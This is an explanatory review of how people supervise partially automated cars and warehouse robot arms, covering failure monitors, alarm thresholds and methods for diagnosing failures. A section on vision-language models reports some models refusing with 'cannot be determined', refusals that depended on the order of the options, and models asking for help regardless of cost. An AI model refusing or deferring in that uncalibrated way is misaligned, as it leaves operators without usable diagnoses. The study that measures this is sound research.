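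Raw counts of takeovers on real roads can mislead. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. They kept only 6,206 for analysis, after removing unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so a log that records only the switch-off can make it look as if the system switched off first.

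Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from moments when the automation was still in control. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the simulated driver would have. If people judge the automation by how they would drive themselves, a cautious driver will take over more often than a bold one using the same software.

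The danger can also continue after a driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

Regulators have faced the same problem. California used to make companies that tested self-driving cars report each disengagement, when the car left automated mode. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now wants data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV says stakeholders pushed for the system-failure measure to avoid many reports of routine switch-offs unrelated to safety.

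A warehouse has better options than a road authority. It can calculate the share of time under human control separately for each operator, as *I3L* (2026) does, so that a nervous supervisor doesn't make one arm look worse than another. This won't reveal whether a supervisor's threshold for taking over shifts over the months. To check that, the warehouse could choose 400 picks at random and have the supervisor leave the arm alone during them, which would measure a 17% failure rate to within about four percentage points. The warehouse can run this test because a dropped box costs little, but it would be too dangerous with a car in traffic.

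### When an update changes the users

Users notice when a robot improves and change how they use it. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), drivers who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving described learning its patterns and switching it on only where they found it predictable. Some noticed changes after updates and needed time to adjust. If an update makes the system more predictable on city streets, drivers may therefore use it more in the city, where it has more chances to fail.

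The same effect could occur in the warehouse. Suppose the staff send the arm mostly boxes, and then an update makes it better at handling both boxes and soft bags. The staff notice and start sending it more bags.

| | Success with boxes | Success with bags | Share of bags | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95% | 80% | 10% | 93.5% |
| Just after the update | 96% | 86% | 10% | 95.0% |
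| Two months later | 96% | 86% | 40% | 92.0% |

Between the first and last rows, performance fell by 1.5 points, even though the arm improved at everything it does. The update added 1.5 points, but the staff's response took away 3. Running the old version on some arms at the same time doesn't fully separate these effects, because staff who know which arms have the update will send them more bags. The comparison isolates the update's effect if a conveyor assigns items to arms at random. If staff choose the arms, it measures the combined effect of the update and their response, which may be what the warehouse's owner most wants to know.

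In the Volvo trial, the effects of two software updates were hard to separate from the effects of changes in how drivers were recruited and trained. The first update kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to cut out, such as curves, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Group C, which drove after both updates, was the most distracted. But its drivers also had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week, and their training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the team couldn't be sure that the differences came from the software.

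### Who takes part and what gets logged

These studies had few participants, all of them volunteers. Twelve of the 14 Tesla drivers were men, and 17 of the 29 Volvo drivers had taken graduate courses. Most of the evidence comes from cars, probably because they already carry the sensors and have millions of owners. We can only guess whether warehouse workers grow careless at the same pace as commuters.

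Outside research on cars, researchers seldom follow one person for long. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that most studies in public places examine single encounters or pool different users, so steady daily use could come from regulars or from newcomers who never return. Other studies collect data on the person but little on their interactions with the robot. For example, *Beyond Usability* (2026), an eight-week study of social robots for autistic children at home, relied mainly on questionnaires and interviews.

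Insurance data have a similar gap, as IIHS notes that claims covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US don't show whether partial automation was on during a crash. A review of robots in aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), recommends logging missed dockings, network drops and recovery times from the first day of a deployment.

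Logging both the person and the robot helps, but it may not identify the cause of a failure. Wang and Zhou had video, driver inputs and vehicle signals for every takeover. In 97 of the 323 cases where the gap to the vehicle ahead closed rapidly, that vehicle was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The researchers still couldn't tell which component was at fault.

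### Misuse or a predictable response to the design

People readily blame a supervisor who stops supervising. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey that ranked motorists' misuse of driver assistance, and distraction by in-car features, as greater risks than mechanical problems. Tesla similarly emphasized drivers' role when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls to Autopilot. Its notice, titled *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, referred to drivers' "continuous driving responsibility".

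The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put more weight on the design. Its investigators analysed 956 reported crashes for *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, a Tesla ran into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving while checking only weakly that the driver was paying attention, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In its own defect report, Tesla conceded that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse.

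Both accounts can be true of the same crash, since either an attentive driver or a stricter safeguard might have prevented it. But they lead to different remedies, and the field studies favour changing the design. In the Volvo trial, training for groups A and B emphasised the system's limits, yet their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled within a month. The Tesla drivers nudged the wheel, the response that the alarm's design rewarded. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners that compared systems that stay on when the driver steers with those that switch off, though a survey is weaker evidence than video of people driving.

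Individual users still matter, as the driver with 12 lockouts shows. But a manufacturer can't choose its customers. Before it sells the system to two million of them, it can find out how a few dozen behave after a month of use.

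## Tests of monitors that warn of failure

A monitor can do some of the watching that people tend to give up after a few weeks. It calculates a score as the robot works, usually each time the policy computes a new plan, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some monitors detect more than 90% of failures in tests. But they often interrupt episodes that would have succeeded, and an alarm doesn't show what has changed.

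### Signals a monitor can use

Researchers distinguish two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the warehouse arm's camera records packaging that wasn't in any training image. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety in the data. If human demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, more data won't show which side the robot should choose. That variety is harmless, so a good monitor has to ignore it.

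An unfamiliar input is one sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that measures unfamiliarity with two small networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary list of numbers. Engineers train the predictor network to reproduce those numbers on inputs from successful episodes. The two networks' outputs are then close on similar inputs but differ more on new kinds of input, and this difference is the score. FIPER adds up the scores over a short window so that a single odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

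Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to failure. In one of Agia's simulated tests, two wheeled robots with arms had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded in 41% of episodes. Three monitors that only compared images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful episode.

A monitor can also check whether the robot's successive plans agree. A policy that plans 16 steps, carries out eight and plans again, like the one at the Toyota Research Institute, plans the remaining eight steps twice. If the policy is working well, the two versions should roughly agree. Agia's method, STAC, samples a batch of plans each time, because two single plans might differ only in which side of an obstacle they pass. It calculates the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared steps and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold,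 STAC raises an alarm.

FIPER measures the entropy of plans sampled at the same moment, which is low when the plans form a few clear groups and high when they scatter. The entropy is 1 bit if 16 plans split evenly between left and right, and 3 bits if they spread evenly over eight directions. Variance would work less well because it can be high for the left-right split even though both directions are good.

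Sampling many plans slows a large policy. *SAFE* (2025) reports that π0 took about 1.5 times as long to compute ten plans as to compute one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by comparing only the single plans that the policy computes anyway. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a black-box monitor that also needs only these plans, so a warehouse could use it without access to the vendor's neural network. The monitor combines the disagreement between successive plans with the size of the planned movements.

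A policy can also fail smoothly, for example by stalling or by moving steadily to the wrong place. To catch this, Agia uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model receives a video of the episode so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons in writing about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered "failure" in every episode, including the successful ones, when it was given a single image instead of a video. With video, it correctly answered "ok" in 91% of the successful episodes in the box test. It took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something.

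A monitor can also use the policy's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces while computing an action. *SAFE* describes a small network, called a probe, that learns to give high scores to activations from failed episodes and low scores to those from successful ones. Engineers label each episode as a success or failure but don't mark when it went wrong. The probe adds less than a millisecond to each computation. Activations from failures in different tasks fell in the same region, so a probe trained on some tasks may work on others.

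*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that engineers must refit a monitor that probes a policy's internal states for each policy, whereas an external monitor can serve several. If the warehouse's vendor updates the policy without refitting the probe, the monitor may become unreliable just when the arm's behaviour changes.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

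Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold from successful episodes alone. Suppose the warehouse arm completes nine successful picks, and the monitor's highest scores, one from each pick, are 12, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30 and 34. The engineers set the threshold at 34. If the next successful pick happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 34 and causing a false alarm.

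With M successful episodes and a target false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the score at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. For 99 episodes and a 5% target, this is the 95th-lowest score. The guarantee is weaker with fewer episodes. Agia used ten to calibrate a test on a real robot, and with that many, even a threshold set at the highest score only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%.

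The threshold can also change during an episode. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful episodes at that moment, plus a margin. This helps because reaching for an object and gripping it may normally produce different scores.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new episodes would not change the probabilities. Drift breaks this assumption. If dust on the lens adds 8 to every score, the nine picks would score from 20 to 42, and three of them would exceed 34. The false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to about a third, even though the arm still picked up every item. Drift that lowered the scores would cause fewer false alarms but hide real failures. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never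 raised an alarm would satisfy it.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that engineers have no episodes from unseen tasks when they set the threshold, but reports that scores in successful episodes stay similar from task to task. However, in *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues built a monitor like the one in *SAFE* and set its threshold for 5% false alarms. On tasks held out from its training, the monitor raised alarms in 26.5% of successful episodes.

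Engineers can partly prepare a monitor for changed conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a probe on episodes they had deliberately altered with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a physical Franka arm running the policy π0, the average F1 over a range of thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm in every episode would have scored 0.73, because most episodes failed. With π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for an alarm in every episode. They note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes missing from the altered episodes.

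### Detection rates in recent tests

Agia's full monitor, Sentinel (2024), runs STAC and the vision-language model side by side and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed smoothly, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. Sentinel detected 93%, but its false-alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

The table compares Sentinel and FIPER with a much simpler monitor from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. This monitor measures how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between plans.

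| Monitor | Robots and tasks | Failures detected | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | Two simulated robots closing a box | 99% | 6% |
| Sentinel | Two simulated robots closing a box | 100% | 13% |
| Sentinel | Real wheeled robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| FIPER, best overall setting | Three simulated and two real tasks | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, guaranteed threshold | Three simulated and two real tasks | 72% | 16% |
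| Progress counter | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus | 88% | 7% |
| Progress counter | π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 52% | 7% |

The rows come from different tasks and policies, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. The chair result is also uncertain, since ten detections out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

FIPER's best overall setting uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With a guaranteed threshold, it detected far fewer failures and still flagged 16% of successes, about three times the average target of 5.5%. The rate was probably this high because the test included block sizes, rope positions and other conditions missing from the calibration episodes.

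FIPER raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the entropy is high. When Römer and colleagues let either condition trigger an alarm, the monitor detected 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successes. Seligmann and colleagues still prefer to raise an alarm on either of their two signals, disagreement between plans and unfamiliar activations, because which one works better depends on the task. They measure this by AUPRC, the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more failures. In a real task with blocks, disagreement between plans scored 0.95 and unfamiliar activations scored 0.73. In a drawer task with a different policy, the scores were 0.83 and 0.90.

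Other papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The simpler of the two probes in *SAFE* averaged 0.81 on simulated tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on unseen ones. *ActProbe* reports a 9.0% lead in AUROC over competing monitors for early detection on unseen tasks. This is encouraging because *ActProbe* needs no access to the network.

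A monitor can have a high AUROC just because failed episodes last longer. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failed episodes ran to the time limit, so counting steps gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers considered only the early part of each episode, the progress counter's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Römer and colleagues similarly found that running totals like STAC's flag failures late, mostly because failed episodes last longer.

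How an experiment ends its failed episodes can affect how well a monitor scores. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.60 for one kind of monitor on two real tasks, compared with 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation with equally few training episodes. In simulation, about 65% of the images in failed episodes came after the failure had begun. On the real robot, an operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of the images, or about two seconds, came after that point. Much of the good performance in simulation may come from recognising failures that have already happened.

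### Ranking moments in a failed run

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be far from a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren ran the OpenVLA policy on five simulated LIBERO tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, but in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

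Mahato and Ren logged the moment of failure as the first time the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, they used the time limit. They then trained a probe on activations from the obscured episodes to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from earlier ones. In the test, they counted only the last 15.

Here AUROC compares individual steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose two steps just before a failure score 0.9 and 0.6, and three earlier steps score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each late step with each earlier one gives six pairs. The late step scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

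Within failed episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 using layer 16 of the network, 0.952 using layer 8 and 0.801 using layer 10. For comparison, Mahato and Ren altered each image slightly and measured how much the policy's action changed. That method scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

The probe may have done so well partly because the test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed from its training. When Mahato and Ren made the camera image jitter instead of covering it, the same probe scored 0.689. They also shifted the colours, but none of those 100 episodes failed, so the probe had no failures to detect. This is odd, because 43 of 100 episodes had failed with normal images. Something besides colour may have differed.

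Mahato and Ren turned the score into an alarm by setting a threshold that 5% of steps with normal images exceeded. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. The layer-16 probe still raised 3.32 warnings per episode. Warnings were active 2.63% of the time, which implies that an episode lasted about 380 steps. An episode of that length has about 19 steps above the threshold on average, so repeated warnings are not surprising.

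Some of the warnings may have been justified, since many episodes failed even with normal images. But Mahato and Ren used the same episodes to set the threshold and to count the warnings, so new episodes could produce more warnings.

The AUROC of 0.972 means that, in episodes known to have failed, steps close to the failure usually scored higher than earlier steps. A warehouse monitor has to predict whether the current pick will fail before the outcome is known. Even within the failed episodes, the probe's AUPRC was only 0.352, so on average about two thirds of the steps it flagged were not among the last 15. Mahato and Ren describe their result as separating moments in hindsight, not as predicting failures in new episodes.

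### When an alarm is worth acting on

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the warehouse arm's failures and flags 5% of its good picks. At the original success rate of 95%, 1,000 picks produce 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. When the success rate falls to 83%, the same number of picks produces 153 correct alarms and about 42 false ones. At 99%, only 9 of roughly 59 alarms are correct, so staff would have good reason to ignore them.

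Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms would cancel the benefit of a failure monitor on a simulated arm if every alarm makes the arm stop, reset and start again. They counted a typical successful episode as a tenth of a reset. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of episodes failed, and each failure wasted time equivalent to about 0.23 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, counting the reset and the new attempt but subtracting the time saved by stopping early. In 1,000 episodes, a monitor that stopped all 137 failures immediately would save the equivalent of about 31 resets. False alarms in 25 of the successful episodes, or 2.9% of them, would cancel this saving.

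The progress counter detected failures at step 133 of 220 on average. At that point, it was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished episode at step 168 did better. With the two strong policies, none of the monitors clearly did better than never intervening. With a deliberately weakened policy, the probe gave a small benefit in three of six tests.

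These results depend on the assumption that a failure only wastes time. If a dropped box would block a conveyor or a robot could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

An alarm also has to arrive while the failure can still be prevented. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout 66 failed episodes and replayed the rest of the episode several times from each saved point. Only 14 episodes had a saved point from which the policy, left to continue, would probably succeed at least half the time. The number rose to 33 if the robot first paused, released anything it was holding and backed away. With one weakened policy, however, the same manoeuvre reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87 episodes. The value of an alarm therefore depends heavily on what the robot does after it.

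### Silent failures and ambiguous alarms

A policy can be confident but wrong. In LIBERO-Plus, when the instruction named the tomato sauce, OpenVLA-OFT still picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. The scene in such a case is familiar and successive plans may agree, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images or scattered plans may raise no alarm.

Detecting this kind of error requires comparing the robot's behaviour with the instruction. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to do this. They created failures by pairing recordings of successful robots with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot lifting a red one. The model classified 90% of simulated recordings correctly and, after some retraining, 74% of real ones. Half of the simulated examples were failures, so guessing would have been right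 50% of the time. The recordings show complete tasks, so these figures don't measure how early the model could have stopped the robot.

Worn gripper pads could also cause a failure without warning, since the camera may not show the wear. Once the item slipped, a monitor could report the failure but not prevent it.

A smudged lens, a new kind of packaging and a bad software update can all raise FIPER's unfamiliarity score. The smudge and the packaging change the image, while the update can change how the policy's network encodes an unchanged image. Both of FIPER's small networks take that encoding as their input. The score is a single number, so when an alarm sounds, the maintenance crew can't tell from the score whether to clean the lens, collect new training data or restore the old software. Comparing scores across arms can distinguish a dirty lens on one arm from a change that affects them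 all, but it can't distinguish an update from new packaging that arrives in the same week.

The type of failure is hard to identify. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify it at the first alarm. In simulation, with seven types of failure, the best version of the probe was right 37% to 40% of the time on familiar tasks and 26% to 30% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real robot, with five types, it was right 57% of the time on familiar tasks but 16% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

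## Tests of methods that name the cause of a failure

Researchers can score a diagnosis only if they know what caused the failure. When the warehouse arm drops a box, they don't know for certain whether the pads or the film made it slip, so they can't mark a program's answer of "worn pads" right or wrong. Most tests therefore use injected faults. Researchers weaken a simulated grip or add noise to a camera image, wait for the robot to fail, and check whether the method names the fault they introduced.

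Early systems were built on the assumption that the robot's recordings contained the cause. REFLECT (2023) prompted a language model to explain the failure from a written summary of the episode. AHA (2025) trained a vision-language model on failures made by altering successful demonstrations. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, object that this line of work never measured whether the cause could be recovered from the recordings, and they begin their study by measuring this.

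### How much each sensor reveals

Pathak and Krishna simulated an arm that follows a fixed script to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The script had to succeed in at least 95% of episodes with no injected fault, so the injected faults caused nearly all the failures. They collected 2,200 failed episodes for each of three kinds of failure, and each episode had one injected cause. They trained small classifiers to predict the cause from one sensor's data. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy when they used two camera frames.

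| Failure | Injected causes | Accuracy | Accuracy from new camera angles | Always guessing the commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp: object slips out | Weak grip, heavy object, slippery surface | 0.442 | 0.345 | 0.347 |
| Detection: object not found | Hidden, absent, wrongly named, dim light | 0.910 | 0.813 | 0.315 |
| Placement: object can't go in | Container closed, full, out of reach | 0.998 | 0.605 | 0.397 |

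A simple classifier can fail even when the data contain the information it needs, so Pathak and Krishna also tried stronger ones on the grasp failures. Adding motion raised the accuracy to 0.503, and a large pretrained image network reached 0.545. A video network trained from start to finish did no better, at 0.531, but a classifier that used only the forces at the wrist and the gripper's own measurements reached 0.986. It still scored at least 0.95 when trained on mild faults and tested on severe ones, or the reverse.

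The placement score of 0.998 came from a shortcut. One of the injected causes moved the container, so the classifier could succeed by learning where the container appeared in the picture. Its accuracy fell to 0.605 on camera angles it had not seen in training. Another standard check, retraining on scrambled labels to see whether accuracy drops to chance, didn't reveal the problem. A published diagnosis score could easily be wrong in the same way if the method wasn't tested on new camera angles.

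Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that the contrast between cameras and force sensors comes partly from the experiment's design. The simulator never draws grip force, weight or friction, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. The score of 0.986 also depends on how finely the causes are divided. Worn pads and slippery film would both count as low friction, so a method could score perfectly on this test without being able to distinguish between them in the warehouse.

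### Six models and the order of the options

Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models eight frames from each failed episode and a list of possible causes, plus the option "cannot be determined". On grasp failures, no model beat the score of 0.400 achieved by always choosing the most common cause in the test episodes. On detection failures, where the images clearly show the answer, every model scored below 0.2, while always choosing the most common cause scored 0.306.

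Three of the models answered "cannot be determined" for most failures. Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on grasp failures depended on the order of the options, although they had looked like sensible caution because the images reveal so little. When the researchers moved "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list to the top, these refusals fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%, and the model chose whichever option came second in 33 of 35 episodes. Two other models, both from the Cosmos family, kept refusing on grasp failures in every arrangement, though one of them stopped refusing on detection failures when the order changed.

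The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

Removing the option to refuse didn't reveal hidden knowledge about grasp failures, where the best score was 0.343. Pathak and Krishna say that accuracy from images never rose above the baseline of always naming the most common cause, but their table shows two exceptions on detection failures, 0.389 and 0.417. These scores represent 14 and 15 correct answers out of 36, compared with 11 for the baseline, so chance could easily explain them.

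When given one sentence stating the relevant fact about the scene, the models picked the right cause 90% to 100% of the time, so Pathak and Krishna converted the force data into ten lines of text. With this text alone, four of the six models scored between 0.457 and 0.543 on grasp failures. The best result was 19 correct answers out of 35, five more than the baseline, which is encouraging but weak evidence. It was also far below the 0.986 scored by a small classifier that read the force data directly. All six models are small, and the study did not include the strongest current models.

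### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that is unsure of its diagnosis can act on it anyway or ask a person. Pathak and Krishna calculate which is cheaper. A correct repair costs 1 unit. A wrong one costs 11, which is 10 to carry it out and undo it, and 1 for the right repair afterwards. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

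act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

ask: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The third term in the second line covers cases where the answer is unhelpful and the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis. The two costs are equal when p is 5/8.5, or 0.588. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

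The threshold depends heavily on the costs. It rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 unit and falls to 0.24 if a question costs 6. If a question costs 10, asking is never worthwhile. The cost of a wrong repair matters just as much. If fitting new pads is cheap enough that a wrong repair costs 5 units in total instead of 11, the threshold drops to about 0.06, and the arm should act on almost any diagnosis.

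None of the six models adjusted to the penalty for asking a question. With an accuracy of about 0.32 on grasp failures, a model should ask when the penalty is 1 or 3 and stop asking when it is 6 or 10. Three models asked in every episode at every penalty, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a robot's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

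The four models measured were more accurate when they asked the simulated person, reaching 0.70 to 0.81, close to that person's 80% reliability. But the simulated person answered in the same words as the list of options. When the researchers reworded the answers as ordinary remarks, such as that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 0.788 to 0.538 and another model's fell from 0.771 to 0.480. Two other models largely kept their accuracy. A warehouse worker who doesn't know the robot's vocabulary may therefore help much less than the simulated person did.

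### Telling a bad sensor from a new environment

Several alarms on different parts of a robot's data can sometimes distinguish a dirty lens from unfamiliar surroundings, which a single general alarm can't do. Hindy, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. Camera noise mainly changes the images, while a new airport with a runway of a different width also changes the range of the aircraft's positions. The researchers therefore ran one test on the images and another on the network's estimates.

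In each test, a classifier tries to tell recent data from old data. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and it is right half the time. After n guesses, of which S were right, the test's score is

M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

The score starts at 1. Each right guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong guess by about 0.54. For pure guessing, these factors average to 1, so the expected next score equals the current one. Such a score is called a martingale, and pure guessing has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever raising this one to 100. The researchers set the alarm at 100, which the score reaches if the first 13 guesses are all right.

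They later added a third test for brightness. The table gives the average number of steps before each test raised an alarm.

| Injected change | Image test | Estimate test | Brightness test | Matching test was first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alarm | 100% |
| Different brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

Every change eventually set off both of the first two tests, so the diagnosis depends on which one goes off first. This works well when a single change begins at a definite moment. But if dust has already set off the image test in March, that test can't go off again when new packaging arrives in April.

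Gradual change can also go undetected for a long time. If the classifier's accuracy stays below about 62%, it guesses wrong too often for the score to grow in a typical run. A thin film of dust that makes recent images only slightly different from old ones may therefore cause no alarm until much more has built up.

In this experiment, the repair that matched the cause reduced the error much more than the other repair did. The noisy camera raised the mean squared error of the estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera reduced it to 0.175, while retraining the network with extra weight on recent images reduced it only to 0.428. At the new airport, the error was 0.771. Retraining reduced it to 0.225, while replacing the working camera left it at 0.759. Hindy and colleagues also tried the image and estimate tests on a small robot that floats on a granite table, where the matching alarms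 took 18 to 23 steps on average. They again added the camera noise in software, so the tests have not been tried on a real ageing sensor.

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) try to identify which sensor is faulty. They treated the policy of a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, as a black box and built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy's output but has a structure people can read. The surrogate predicts the target for each joint as a regular gait plus a correction, which is a sum with a separate term for each sensor input.

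The method first records the normal corrections at 20 points in the stride. When the robot walks badly, the method flags every correction more than two standard deviations from normal. It then adds up how far each sensor's terms pushed those corrections in the abnormal direction, and the sensor with the highest total is the suspect. A repair program either replaces the suspect sensor's reading with its normal average for that point in the stride, or estimates a constant error and subtracts it. The original policy stays in control throughout.

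The method identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 injected faults. Without repair, the robot walked properly in 259 of 640 episodes. With diagnosis from earlier faulty runs and repair in new ones, it walked properly in 429. A version that was always given the true sensor reached 451, so the diagnosis provided most of the possible benefit. When the method had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within the same episode, the robot walked properly in 382. The method raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes.

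These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the team chose ten of the faults partly for how well the method had handled them in early trials. It identified 19 of the other 27. Among the repaired faults, success rose from 32% to 76% on the chosen ones and from 47% to 60% on the rest. On two other simulated robots, the method identified 6 of 13 faults and 8 of 13 faults, respectively.

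A model that imitates a policy closely can evidently be almost useless for explaining its failures. Ziegler and colleagues built a second surrogate from decision trees, and both surrogates predicted the policy's actions in healthy walking almost equally well, accounting for about 97.7% of the variation. But the second identified only 5 of the 37 faults, and repairs based on it raised the number of good walks only to 277, which is within the range of chance. The two surrogates also flagged different corrections as abnormal, so the way they attributed the faults may not fully explain the difference in their results.

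### Fluent explanations and correct ones

MIND, the method described in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, uses a policy's internal activations to explain its failures in plain English. These activations are hard to interpret because each number combines information about many things. MIND trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert them into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The nonzero numbers, called features, are easier to interpret.

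MIND then matches features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, both in the episodes used for naming and in new ones. During a run, the method records which named features are active and calculates a failure score as a weighted sum, so it can split the score exactly into a contribution from each concept. A language model turns the record and the largest contributions into a short note.

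If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or simply closed too early. If "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not, MIND would attribute the failure to an early decision to close.

The researchers forced the features on to test whether they influence the robot. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 movements, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, forcing on the feature for one direction made the arm move that way less often, in 6% of steps instead of 36%. A feature that reliably accompanies an action can therefore make that action less frequent when forced on.

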